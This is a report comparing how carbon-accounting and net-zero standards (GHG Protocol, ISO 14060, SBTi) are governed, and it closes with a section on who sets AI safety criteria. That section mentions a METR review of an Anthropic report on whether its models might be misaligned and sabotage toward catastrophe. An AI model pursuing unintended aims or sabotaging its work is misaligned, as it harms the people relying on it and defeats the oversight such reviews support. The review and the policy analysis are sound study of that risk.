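Ownership of the finished standard is just as unsettled. The terms of reference make the Protocol's hosts and ISO joint owners of the terms themselves, but do not cover who will own the standard. Each organization may decide how to make the joint texts available, and may change that decision at any time. The Protocol gives its standards away and plans to keep doing so for non-commercial use. ISO usually sells its standards, and the copyright page of ISO's *Greenhouse gases — Carbon footprint of products* (2013), a forerunner of ISO 14067, reserves all rights. ISO could therefore end up selling a text that the Protocol gives away.

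### Progress in 2026

GHG Protocol received more than 450 applications for its places in the joint product group and announced its choices in April. The group met in mid-July but has not published a timetable, according to Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*.

The Protocol had planned to consult the public on a revised Corporate Standard in the second quarter of 2026, but in June its Steering Committee unanimously approved a longer timetable, according to the minutes (GHG Protocol, 2026). The new timetable runs to the end of 2028, with a single consultation in the second quarter of 2027. Tim Mohin, who became the Protocol's first chief executive that June, told Trellis that the unified standard would take effect in 2028.

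In November ISO's secretary general, Sergio Mujica, said ISO was working with the Protocol and others but that their solutions were "not necessarily fully interoperable or compatible" (Sustainability Online, *ISO's Sergio Mujica on the role of international standards*, 2026). More than a year after the announcement, the partners have not published a joint draft.

### Cullenward's study of the Protocol's governance

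Danny Cullenward, an economist and lawyer at the University of Pennsylvania, published his study in April 2026. He discloses that he was a member of the Protocol's Board at the time and had filed a formal complaint against it. He was therefore a party to the dispute, but he also had access that outside reviewers such as McGivern and colleagues lacked.

His first criticism concerns representation. He sorted the members of the two governing bodies by their current affiliations:

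| Background | Independent Standards Board | Steering Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | 5 | 8 |
| Academia and research | 4 | 0 |
| Environmental groups | 0 | 2 |
| Government and standards bodies | 2 | 1 |

The Board's rules rank scientific integrity above every other consideration. Cullenward argues that without environmental groups taking part, the scientists have to oppose business members directly and start to look like one more interest group. He also doubts that Steering Committee members without research experience can judge whether the Board put science first.

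The business members don't have enough votes to control the Board, however. Approval takes eight of the 11 votes, so any four members can block a proposal. The business members can do that, and so can the four academics if they vote together. When the two groups disagree, deadlock is therefore more likely than capture.

He also criticizes the Board's lack of transparency. The Board had met since September 2024 without publishing minutes, although its rules required them. It voted by secret ballot, so even members did not know how their colleagues voted. Members had signed non-disclosure agreements, and the Protocol did not have to publish their complaints or its replies.

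Cullenward expects the partnership with ISO to make both problems worse. The Protocol names every member of its own working groups and publishes slides and other papers from their meetings. The joint group's terms do not require it to name its members, and they contain a weaker commitment to balance between industry, researchers and campaigners. Cullenward found 23 names on the Protocol's website, apparently its own nominees, but none of ISO's. He warns that the rules would allow the partners to form a largely anonymous group of well over 100 people, with academics and civil society making up less than a fifth.

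He recommends that the Protocol:

- reserve seats for environmental groups and independent scientists on both governing bodies;
- name all members of joint groups and make balance compulsory;
- publish minutes that show how each member voted;
- publish complaints and the official replies;
- release Board members from their non-disclosure agreements.

The Protocol has since met some of these demands by publishing Board minutes, including some from 2025, with vote totals but no names. Staff also promised aggregate information about the members of the joint product group, according to the June minutes in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). That could show how many members come from industry, but not which companies they work for.

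In October more than 40 organizations and experts backed a set of governance principles for corporate standards. WRI's president, Ani Dasgupta, welcomed them and agreed that no single industry should have disproportionate influence. He also argued that voluntary standards, unlike public policy, have little effect if companies don't use them. That is a reason to consult companies closely, but it doesn't justify concealing who writes the standards.

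### The forest carbon dispute

Cullenward's complaint, which he filed with the forest scientist Heather Keith, concerned how companies should count the carbon in wood. Suppose a forest would absorb 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year if nobody touched it, but absorbs only 60,000 because a timber company harvests part of it. A proposal from forest industry and landowner groups would have the company report the overall change in the forest, a removal of 60,000 tonnes. Scientists in the working group proposed to compare the harvest with no harvest, which gives a loss of 40,000 tonnes. (The example ignores carbon that stays in the wood products.)

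In a pilot study of the industry method, one American paper company's use of wood was counted as a removal of 45 million tonnes, according to SourceMaterial's *Lobbyists push for declaration that felling trees helps the climate* (2026). SourceMaterial also reports that IKEA and the timber company Weyerhaeuser helped fund the Protocol's work on land use.

The Board could not agree on either method, and in January 2026 the Protocol published its land standard without a rule for forests. Cullenward resigned on 8 June. In his letter, which reddmonitor printed in *The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has “delegated forest carbon accounting standards”*, he objects that the Board's chair brought in outside experts after a confidential industry complaint. Minutes from GHG Protocol (2026) confirm that the chair invited four scientists in response to a complaint from a working group member. Cullenward adds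 that the complaint had named these experts as likely supporters of the industry's position, and that the Board did not know this.

A spokesperson for the Protocol said an independent review had found "some process shortcomings" but "no material breach" of the rules. The reviewer presented a summary to the Board in April (GHG Protocol, 2026), but the Protocol did not publish the complaint or its reply. It did agree to release the two proposals and anonymized pilot results, which Cullenward had asked for, alongside its *Forest Carbon Accounting Request for Information* (2026). In August Searchinger, a Princeton researcher who was technical director for land issues at WRI, said he would also leave over the process, according to *Dispute Over Counting Forest Carbon Roils Global Standard-Setter*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Tree Frog Creative.

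Cullenward's most serious charge about ISO is that the Protocol has in effect handed forest carbon to a secret, industry-led joint group. The Board's June minutes partly support this. Staff told members that ISO's existing standards on the subject could inform the joint group's work. But they also said that the Protocol would decide nothing until its public consultation ended, and the Board would still have to approve any joint text. Outsiders can't check whether industry leads the group, because ISO's nominees are not public.

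The forest industry prefers ISO. *Concerns Regarding ISO’s Proposed Collaboration with the GHG Protocol*, by the International Council of Forest and Paper Associations (ICFPA), praises ISO's standards on wood products and urges ISO to abandon the collaboration unless the Protocol adopts ISO's procedures. The council fears that the Protocol's texts will displace ISO's. Its position fits Cullenward's suspicion that ISO's rules suit the industry better, though companies may also value a procedure they know well.

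### What each side gains and gives up

*Harmonisation of ISO and GHG-P standards must raise the quality bar* (Faecks and Lyngseth, 2025) supports a merger if it combines ISO's formal recognition in law with the Protocol's detailed guidance and more open working groups. Faecks and Lyngseth write for two environmental organizations, Carbon Market Watch and ECOS.

The joint corporate standard probably adds the least to the Protocol's standing, because governments already use the Protocol's rules for company disclosure. The joint product standard could add more. WTO law favors the use of international standards in product rules, such as a limit on the carbon footprint of imported steel, and the Protocol's standards do not have that status on their own.

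ISO gains a method that companies already know. The joint corporate standard will start with the Protocol's users, whereas ISO will have to persuade companies to use its net-zero standard alongside or instead of SBTi's. Companies that have built their data systems around the Protocol also have less reason to resist an ISO standard based on it.

Restricted access to papers is a documented drawback, but so far only for the product standard. The joint group's minutes go into an ISO repository that its members can read, while the public gets a high-level summary. Critics will therefore find it hard to trace a weak provision to the argument that produced it. Even the Board had limited information about the partnership. In January, four months after the announcement, staff were still offering Board members written documentation of how the partnership would work (GHG Protocol, 2026). In June, Cullenward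 was still asking for the release of any written agreement with ISO.

The delay to the corporate draft is also documented, but ISO is only partly responsible. The Protocol also had to handle nearly 1,100 comments on its electricity rules, and it had not completed a major revision of its corporate standards for more than a decade before ISO joined. Future revisions may well take longer if two organizations have to approve each change, but this is still a prediction.

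The fear that large companies will dominate the joint group is plausible. Faecks and Lyngseth write that such companies often have too much weight in ISO's working groups because they can afford to take part, while outside organizations have limited rights. Without a membership list, we cannot tell how far this applies to the joint group. Faecks and Lyngseth also worry that a merger could weaken the rules on carbon credits and certificates, but nobody can judge this before a draft appears.

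The partners could remove the risk of paid access now by making a binding promise to keep the joint texts free for companies and their critics. Suppliers need to read the method to calculate a product's footprint, and journalists need to read it to check the result. ISO's draft net-zero standard already requires companies to use pathways whose assumptions anyone can read free of charge. The Protocol's plan to keep its standards free would largely solve the problem, but it is only a plan, and the partners have not defined "non-commercial" use.

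## ISO and the Science Based Targets initiative compared on legitimacy, rigor and uptake

Once ISO and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol finish their joint standards, companies will count emissions in much the same way whether they follow ISO or SBTi, but they will still face two sets of net-zero criteria. A company can follow both, because ISO's draft treats the requirements of any other greenhouse gas program that applies to the company as additional to its own.

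### The Oxford review of five standard-setters

The most detailed comparison of the two organizations' governance is a review McGivern and colleagues published in September 2026. It also covers the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and two bodies that write corporate reporting rules, the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) and the IFRS Foundation. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the researchers compared each organization with good practice, as described by the OECD, ISEAL and others, on four dimensions of governance. They did not score or rank the organizations.

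The review has some limits as an outside check. All five organizations contributed extensively to it, and some findings rest on what their staff told the researchers. The IKEA Foundation paid for the work and gave guidance throughout. One of the researchers, Kaya Axelsson, had been a technical author of ISO's 2022 guidelines. The researchers describe their purpose as shared learning rather than external judgement, and their tone is milder than in Cullenward's study of the Protocol, though they criticize ISO quite strongly in places.

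ISO's oversight of its procedure is more independent than SBTi's. Its Technical Management Board oversees whether committees follow the rules, and nobody sits on both that board and the ISO Council. SBTi has no separate body for this, so its trustees do it themselves. In the dispute of April 2024, staff accused the trustees of breaking the procedure that the trustees were responsible for enforcing. McGivern and colleagues suggest that all five organizations consider oversight committees with outside members, who might hold half the seats.

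ISO's rules on conflicts of interest are also more visible than SBTi's. ISO publishes its code of ethics, applies the conflict rules to technical committees and has the code read out at the start of their meetings. In their summary of the review, McGivern and colleagues praise ISO's policy for setting out what to do after someone identifies a conflict. SBTi's code also covers its technical bodies, but SBTi does not publish it.

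However, outsiders cannot check how well ISO's rules work because ISO, alone among the five, does not name the experts who draft its standards. ISO told the researchers that it does not publish names because national bodies appoint the experts, the finished standard represents national positions, and a list could exaggerate the weight of individuals. It also said that publishing names would be a burden, since some 60,000 experts are working on more than 4,500 standards at any one time.

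McGivern and colleagues reply that the first draft still matters even though votes follow, because its writers decide which options the voters see. They ask ISO to publish at least the organizations, sectors and types of stakeholder in each working group. The argument about administrative burden is also weak for a single prominent standard, since ISO could name the few hundred people working on ISO 14060 without doing the same for every other standard.

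SBTi names the members of its expert working groups and publishes their meeting minutes. The groups only advise the Technical Council, whose minutes are also public. The review's summary singles out SBTi's detailed terms of reference for these roles as an example for others.

### Who pays for the work

Philanthropy supplied about 73% of SBTi's funding in 2024, but SBTi staff told McGivern and colleagues that most of the charity's money since 2025 has come from its validation subsidiary. The researchers see an advantage in this, because thousands of paying companies are less able to put pressure on SBTi than a few large donors. They also see a tension between increasing that income and keeping the standard ambitious, and ask who will independently oversee it. SBTi can ignore a single company that threatens to leave, but if a stricter rule would put off a tenth of all applicants, it now has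 more to lose than it did when foundations supplied most of its funding.

ISO gets its money from national members' subscriptions, sales of standards and fees for technical work. The largest cost is the experts' time, which doesn't appear in ISO's accounts because national bodies and the participants themselves pay for it. The working group on ISO 14060 met for 41 days over two years. A steel company that expects the standard to affect it for decades can easily justify sending an employee to all of those meetings, but a campaign group with ten staff probably can't.

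ISO has less financial reason than SBTi to please the companies that use its criteria, but its drafting depends more on the organizations that can afford to take part.

### Comments and appeals

At several of the organizations, McGivern and colleagues found it difficult to trace how comments and evidence had shaped a final decision. According to SBTi's *Developing the Corporate Net-Zero Standard*, its plans for Version 2.0 included reports on the consultation and pilot tests, and a document explaining the reasons for its conclusions. ISO's working group must address every comment from national members, but does so inside the committee system.

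ISO and SBTi also differ in how outsiders can challenge a decision after it is made. At ISO, national bodies hold the right of appeal, so a company or campaign group that objects to a committee's decision has to persuade one of them to appeal. SBTi accepts feedback on Version 2.0 from anyone through an online form, and must hold a formal consultation on the standard between one and five years after approving it, according to SBTi (2026). Critics can use the form and the consultation to try to reopen a question, but neither is an appeal against the original decision.

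### Industry influence in ISO committees

Older research suggests that the concern about ISO's drafting groups is justified. *Who Develops ISO Standards?* (Morikawa and Morrison, 2004), a survey for the Pacific Institute, found that industry and richer countries dominated participation, while non-governmental organizations and poorer countries had little presence. ISO has since expanded its support for developing countries, but Faecks and Lyngseth made a similar complaint about large companies in 2025. The survey is hard to repeat properly because membership lists are not public.

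In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli (2011) asked companies in the United States and Europe about their experience of international standard-setting. They argue that technical expertise alone does not decide what ends up in a standard, and that influence in ISO depends heavily on how well a country's own standards system gathers its industries' views early and presents them with one voice. European companies tended to do better than American ones for this reason, despite the huge American market.

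ISO's main safeguards are its consensus rule and its national ballots. It also has a committee on developing countries, an action plan to help them take part, and guidance for national bodies on involving different stakeholders.

These safeguards work better against a dominant country than against a dominant industry. Each country has one vote, so the United States or China can't push a text through alone. But a multinational can have employees on the national committees of many countries, and so can its competitors. If most of those committees are mostly industry experts, their separate votes do little to check industry. McGivern and colleagues found little evidence that most of the organizations they reviewed enforce a balance of interests, and they suggest quotas in some cases.

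ISO can show that countries approved a standard but not who drafted it. SBTi can show who drafted and approved its text, but those people have no mandate beyond their appointment by SBTi. National approval is probably more valuable to a government that wants to cite the criteria in law. A researcher who suspects that one industry has weakened a clause will learn more from SBTi's minutes.

### The two sets of rules side by side

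Neither set of criteria is stricter on every point:

| Subject | ISO 14060, draft | SBTi, Version 2.0 | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature goal | 1.5°C by 2100 with low or no overshoot, though the budget in its annex implies a peak of about 1.6°C | 1.5°C by 2100 | Similar |
| Net-zero target | Required | Optional | ISO |
| Scope 1 | Cumulative budget that counts emissions since 2020 | Usually a path that starts from the latest year's emissions | ISO |
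| Scope 3 coverage in the near term | Sources above thresholds that the company sets and explains | Categories that make up at least 5%, with listed exclusions; optional for smaller companies | SBTi for larger companies, ISO for smaller ones |
| Type of Scope 3 target | Emissions cuts | Emissions cuts, or a growing share of suitable suppliers, customers or products | ISO |
| Carbon credits | Do not count as cuts; company must fund some climate action, with no minimum | Do not count as cuts; funding is voluntary until 2035 | ISO, slightly |
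| Missed target | Company can lose its claim under defined conditions | Company must cut faster; SBTi has not yet set minimum progress | ISO |
| Lobbying | Company must work to align it with the Paris Agreement | Recommended | ISO |
| Who must check | Company chooses | Recognized validation body, plus independent assurance of larger companies' data | SBTi |

ISO has the stricter rule in most rows, but the effect of those rules also depends on who applies them, which is covered in the last row. A strict rule that a company applies to itself may have less effect than a looser one applied by an outsider.

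The two also differ in which companies can take part. Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, a law firm's briefing, reports that SBTi is continuing its pause on validating companies directly involved in fossil fuel exploration. ISO excludes no industry, so an oil producer could make a claim under ISO 14060 if it met the requirements, which include targets for moving away from fossil fuels. ISO sets no date for completing that move, and a company that checked its own claim would therefore have a lot of room to interpret the requirement.

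### A washing machine maker under both standards

An invented Swedish company makes washing machines. It has 1,500 employees, so SBTi places it in Category A, the group with the fuller requirements. In 2027 it causes a million tonnes of emissions:

| Source | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Scope 1: its factories | 10,000 |
| Scope 2: its purchased energy | 10,000 |
| Scope 3: electricity that the machines sold that year will use | 700,000 |
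| Scope 3: steel, plastic and components | 200,000 |
| Scope 3: everything else, in small categories | 80,000 |

Under SBTi's simplest method, the company sets targets for its factories' emissions along a straight line from 10,000 tonnes in 2027 to a residual level in 2050, here 1,000 tonnes. Its target after five years is about 8,000 tonnes. Between 2028 and 2050 the factories would emit a total of roughly 122,000 tonnes.

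That plan fails under ISO's draft if the company uses the budget method in the annex. Multiplying its 2020 emissions of 10,000 tonnes by the industry factor of 18.1 gives a budget of 181,000 tonnes for 2020 to 2050. If its emissions stayed level, it would have used 80,000 tonnes by the end of 2027 and have 101,000 left. It could stay within that by cutting its annual emissions by 500 tonnes each year and reaching the residual level in 2045. Its five-year target would then be 7,500 tonnes a year.

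The five-year targets differ by about 500 tonnes, or 0.05% of this company's footprint. The budget rule would matter much more to a steelmaker or cement company, because most of its emissions come from its own plants.

Scope 3 makes a bigger difference here. SBTi's rules require the company to cover the machines' electricity use and the purchased materials, because each exceeds 5% of Scope 3. It can leave out the small categories, so its near-term targets cover 92% of Scope 3. The company can set these targets without promising fewer tonnes. For the machines, it promises to raise lower-carbon models from 40% to 60% of its sales. For materials, it promises to raise the share of its suppliers with science-based targets from 20% to 40%.

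ISO's draft requires the company to set emissions targets for significant sources. Both of its large sources should qualify under any reasonable threshold, so it promises to cut their emissions by a fifth, from 900,000 tonnes to 720,000. It can add targets for models or suppliers, but these do not replace the emissions target. The draft also requires it to commit to net zero, which SBTi leaves optional.

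At this point the company can announce that SBTi Services has validated its near-term targets. Under ISO's draft, it can say it is "committed to implementing a net zero aligned transition plan", with 2050 as its target date. Customers may well find ISO's wording more impressive, even though the company could have checked that claim itself.

Five years later, the company has met its promises about models and suppliers. Each new machine causes 20% fewer emissions, but the company sells 50% more of them, so emissions from their electricity use rise from 700,000 tonnes to 840,000. Purchased materials cause another 270,000 tonnes, bringing the total from the two sources to 1.11 million tonnes.

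SBTi would record two targets as met. The company may describe its sales and suppliers as more aligned with net zero, but SBTi's rules don't let it claim to have reduced emissions, because that claim must be based on its emissions inventory. It must also publish the increase in its emissions. Under ISO's draft, the company has missed its target by 54%, and its Scope 3 emissions are higher than when it started. It loses its claim and can't enter a recovery period, which requires emissions to be falling in every scope.

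ISO's result is easier to explain to someone who thinks a company on a net-zero pathway should emit less. But it may be unfair to this company. If its machines replaced competitors' machines that emitted much more, its growth may have reduced total emissions. SBTi's rules can account for that kind of improvement, but they also allow SBTi to validate targets that a company can meet while its own emissions rise.

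ISO's draft also requires companies that sell "climate solutions", meaning lower-emission alternatives to existing products, to set separate targets for that part of the business in physical units, such as emissions per wash. ISO does not explain whether these targets add to the emissions targets or replace them. If they replace them, the washing machine maker could argue that it had succeeded after all. ISO should settle this before publication, because many manufacturers could describe their latest model as a climate solution.

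A less honest version of the company illustrates the checker's role. Sales stay flat and the machines do not improve, but the company now assumes that its customers wash at lower temperatures. This reduces the estimated emissions from electricity use by a quarter, from 700,000 tonnes to 525,000, and makes the Scope 3 target achievable. The correct response is to apply the new assumption to the base year too, which removes the apparent cut.

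Both standards have rules for recalculating the base year. Under SBTi's, a company has to assess changes in method at the end of the five years and recalculate if they alter a scope's emissions by at least 5%. An accredited outsider then has to give the figures limited assurance. This check may miss the problem, but an outsider has less reason to overlook it. Under ISO's draft, the person who decides whether the new assumption is acceptable could work in the same office as the person who made it.

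Whether ISO or SBTi is stricter depends on who checks the ISO claim. An investor could reasonably trust an ISO claim checked by an accredited verifier more than an SBTi validation, at least for a company that has reached its first targets. If the company checked the ISO claim itself, the investor could reasonably trust the SBTi validation more.

### Agreement and vagueness in other guidance

ISO and SBTi differ partly because some questions remain unsettled. *A systematic review of the voluntary governance landscape* (Becker et al., 2026), a peer-reviewed article, examines voluntary net-zero guidance for companies and other organizations. It does, however, find agreement that organizations should set interim targets, measure Scope 3 emissions and set targets for them, and report carbon credits separately from cuts in their own emissions. Becker and colleagues argue that organizations, formal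 standards and regulations should adopt these points urgently.

The article, published in April 2026, found the guidance vague, short of practical detail or contradictory on how to reduce Scope 3 emissions, phase out fossil fuels and build justice and equity into a plan. It does not assess SBTi's final text or ISO's public draft, which both came out two months later, but its findings predict quite well where the two texts agree.

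ISO and SBTi both follow the consensus on interim targets and carbon credits. Both require larger companies to set Scope 3 targets, but they disagree about whether a promise about suppliers or products is enough. On fossil fuels, ISO requires targets but sets no deadline, while SBTi requires relevant companies to commit to phasing out revenue from unabated fossil fuels in line with net-zero pathways. On equity, ISO mainly requires disclosure, though its optional budget method gives companies in poorer countries more time. SBTi recommends that companies in high-income countries reach net zero well before 2050 and asks less of many smaller companies elsewhere.

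Moving criteria into ISO is easiest where private initiatives already agree, because national votes can give an existing consensus more authority but don't create a method where none exists. The ISO process has not produced a precise answer on equity, for example, despite having two years and hundreds of participants.

### Companies and governments that use the criteria

SBTi is far ahead of ISO in the number of companies, having validated the targets of more than 11,000. McGivern and colleagues cite its estimate that it covers 41% of the global economy by market capitalization. That is a measure of the value of companies' shares, so the figure reflects investors' portfolios more than emissions, since a software company can be worth more than several steelmakers while emitting far less.

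ISO has no comparable figures for its guidelines or its carbon neutrality standard, and no company can conform to ISO 14060 until ISO publishes it. The lack of uptake so far therefore doesn't mean ISO 14060 has failed, but ISO's general reputation isn't evidence that companies will use it.

ISO can probably best reach companies through the certification industry. Firms such as BSI and NQA already audit many companies against ISO 14001, ISO's environmental management standard, and could offer ISO 14060 checks to the same clients. The draft would make this fairly easy because, according to ISO, companies can use their existing management systems to handle many of the requirements.

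Large buyers could create demand as well. In the early 2000s Ford and General Motors asked their suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, which gave thousands of smaller firms a commercial reason to do so. SBTi's criteria include this mechanism in the form of supplier targets. ISO's draft recommends similar targets and refers companies to SBTi's guidance on setting them. However, if a buyer accepted ISO claims without asking who had checked them, its suppliers could comply with little effort.

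Private standard-setters outside ISO have also done well at getting their standards cited in law, which is supposed to be ISO's great advantage. According to McGivern and colleagues, more than 40 jurisdictions have adopted or use the IFRS Foundation's climate and sustainability disclosure standards, and more than 80 use or refer to GRI's standards. The European Union and California already rely on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol.

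Governments also promote SBTi without making it law. Japan's Ministry of the Environment has published a guide for companies, *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version2.0について* (2026), which explains the new version, its two categories of company and the dates it takes effect. By explaining a private standard in Japanese, the ministry is treating it as something companies will need.

Governments can therefore use privately developed standards, at least in rules on what companies disclose. ISO may have a greater advantage where a government wants to regulate products, because of trade law, or wants accredited auditors to check claims. SBTi also warns companies that meeting its standards is not a substitute for complying with the law. A regulator could cite SBTi's criteria but would have to build much of the enforcement itself.

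### Evidence from ISO 14001

ISO 14001, which dates from 1996, shows that an ISO environmental standard can become popular without setting limits on pollution. It requires an organization to adopt an environmental policy, set objectives, assign responsibilities and audit its own system. A factory can therefore be certified and still pollute heavily.

Companies may declare their own conformity with ISO 14001, as they could with ISO 14060, but hundreds of thousands of sites have paid for outside certification because customers and others value it more. This is the best available evidence that companies won't necessarily rely on checking themselves just because ISO lets them. However, companies that use ISO 14001 mainly to reassure business customers are dealing with people who ask for certificates, whereas net-zero claims are also aimed at the public, who usually don't ask for them.

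In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 facilities that the United States regulated as major sources of air pollution, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others did. Facilities that already took the environment seriously may be more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Potoski and Prakash adjusted for each facility's earlier emissions and record of complying with regulations, and the result held up. These adjustments cannot rule out every difference between the two groups, but the study is stronger than a before-and-after comparison.

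*Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) is less encouraging. It reports that much of the compliance at certified organizations in Canada was ceremonial. Staff prepared documents for the auditors, but the system had limited influence on daily work. The two studies are compatible, because certification can improve the average even if many organizations change little except their paperwork.

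This evidence modestly supports the idea that ISO 14060 could reduce emissions if an outside body checks the claims. An audited system such as ISO 14001 can lead to cuts even when the penalty for failure is weak. ISO 14060 might do better because it requires emissions targets, which ISO 14001 does not.

The evidence is much weaker for other uses of the new standard. The American facilities had outside certificates, so the study does not show that companies that check themselves would improve. It also concerned pollution from the facilities' own equipment, which managers control and the government was already regulating. Most of the washing machine maker's emissions come from power stations that supply its customers, and auditing its offices does not give it control over those emissions.

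SBTi's survey of its own participants is weaker evidence than the American study. Researchers could test SBTi's effect the way Potoski and Prakash tested the effect of certificates, by comparing companies that have validated targets with similar companies that don't. They could run the same test on ISO 14060 some years after it is published, but only if someone keeps a public record of who has made a claim and who checked it.

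### Two years for a revision and two for a draft

The latest projects took about the same time to reach June 2026, but they had not reached the same stage:

| Stage | ISO 14060 | SBTi Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | June 2024 | About mid-2024 |
| First draft for public comment | June 2026 | March 2025 |
| Second draft for public comment | None so far | November 2025 |
| Final text | Expected in 2027 | June 2026 |
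| First use | After publication | February 2027 |

According to Hans and Mooldijk, SBTi's revision took two years. SBTi published the final text six days before ISO opened its draft to the public. If ISO publishes in 2027, it will have taken about a year longer than SBTi. SBTi also showed outsiders a draft 15 months before ISO did, although ISO's national members had commented on an earlier ISO draft.

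The comparison makes SBTi look slightly better than it should, because SBTi was revising a standard it had used since 2021. ISO had only recommendations to build on, and had to turn them into requirements that countries with very different economies could accept. But SBTi began its revision during a governance crisis and lost its chief executive that summer.

Over a longer period, SBTi was faster than ISO. Companies could use SBTi's first net-zero standard in October 2021, about six years before ISO's is likely to be available. SBTi also issued four minor revisions between April 2023 and April 2026, for example to correct its rules on bioenergy and consolidate its documents.

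A formal standards body can work quickly when it skips the national vote. ISO's workshop produced the 2022 guidelines in three months, much less time than SBTi needed for either consultation or revision. But the guidelines contained no requirements, so ISO had to start again in 2024. The second effort took longer, in large part because ISO had to agree on rules that a verifier could apply and give countries the chance to reject them.

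Companies may start using the new SBTi and ISO standards in the same year if ISO keeps to its timetable, even though SBTi is ahead in publishing. They can choose SBTi's old version until the end of January 2028, and SBTi expects it to "remain attractive to many companies" as a way into the system.

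## Who sets the criteria for AI safety commitments now

Companies that promise to develop AI safely still write most of the criteria themselves, while companies with net-zero targets will soon be able to choose between two detailed sets of outside criteria. ISO, the European Union, California and the White House have all added AI requirements or commitments since 2023. Most of these require developers to have thresholds and controls, but let them decide where to set the thresholds and how strong to make the controls.

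### Frameworks that developers write and revise

The central document is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for in its most advanced ("frontier") models and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an early one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

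Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it releases such a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. In the terms used for climate claims, this is a first-party check against first-party criteria.

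The developer can also change the criteria. Anthropic did so in February 2026 with version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In earlier versions, it had promised to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. Version 3 separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and no longer included a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also promised regular public reports on the risks from its models, with outside review in some cases.

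Anthropic's argument may be right, and the new reports give outsiders more to examine than the old policy did. But Anthropic both made the commitment and decided when it no longer applied. SBTi also revises its criteria, but no single company can revise them for itself.

A framework usually contains no penalty for breaking it. A developer that breaks its framework may get bad publicity or lose staff and customers, and since January 2026 it may also face a fine in California.

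### Industry guidance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the Forum published a series of technical reports on frontier safety frameworks, covering how to choose thresholds, assess capabilities, design safeguards and use outside assessors. The reports give developers a shared vocabulary, and a company writing its first framework could learn a good deal from them.

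They are guidance, however, and the Forum does not check whether its members follow it. They resemble ISO's 2022 net-zero guidelines in this respect, but the participants differed. Anyone could register for ISO's workshop, whereas the Forum's members are the companies whose frameworks the guidance concerns.

The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the newest set of AI safety commitments, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed these ten commitments, the Dumfries House Principles, in December 2026. They are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had invited developers to a meeting two months earlier. The principles commit developers to a "human-centred approach", which is too general for an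 auditor to use as a threshold.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside experts sometimes examine a developer's safety claims in detail. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published a review of Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In the report, Anthropic considered whether its models might be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developer did not intend, and might act on those aims in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

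METR had access to an unredacted version of the report. It agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk but disputed parts of the argument.

This review went deeper than the checks SBTi's validators carry out, because METR asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion. But METR had no outside criteria to apply. It could not pass or fail the report, and Anthropic did not have to change anything as a result. A different reviewer might have asked for stronger evidence. The review also covered only one company's models.

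### No validator for safety frameworks

No organization appears to validate AI safety commitments the way SBTi validates climate targets. A body that did so would need published criteria that apply to every developer, a procedure for developers to submit their frameworks, the power to turn developers down, and a public list of those that pass.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts grades the leading AI developers. The grades let readers compare companies, but they come from a critic, and the Institute grades developers whether or not they apply.

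Certification of AI agents is closer in form. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as handling customers' refunds. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2, a common type of audit of a technology supplier's security and other controls, with certification of the agents to the AIUC-1 standard, including new technical tests every quarter. This may be useful to a business that buys an agent, but the public would not learn from it whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its developer had kept a promise about that risk.

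### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

AI developers can already be certified to an ISO standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organization uses to manage its work on AI. A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote the standard, and national members approved it by vote.

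To conform, an organization must adopt an AI policy, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists controls on subjects such as data, documentation and suppliers. The organization compares its own controls with the list and has to justify leaving out any listed control.

Certification firms check organizations against the standard. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these firms, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems, under which a certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year. If an organization does not correct a serious fault, the firm can suspend or withdraw its certificate. The organization may then lose a contract, but it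 has not broken any law unless a government has made the standard compulsory.

A hypothetical example shows what such a certificate does not settle. A developer's policy is to test every new model in a laboratory trial with novices, half of whom can use the model. It treats the model as dangerous if the share who complete a risky biological procedure is more than 20 percentage points higher with the model than without it. In the trial, 10% succeed without the model and 40% with it, a 30-point difference that crosses the threshold.

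The developer's managers discuss the result, add a filter that blocks some questions about biology, record their reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and release the model. The developer can then show the auditor a policy, a test, a record of the decision and a named person responsible for it. The auditor may well find that the management system conforms. An auditor should object if managers hide a result or skip a step in their own procedure, but the standard sets no limit on how much a model may help a novice.

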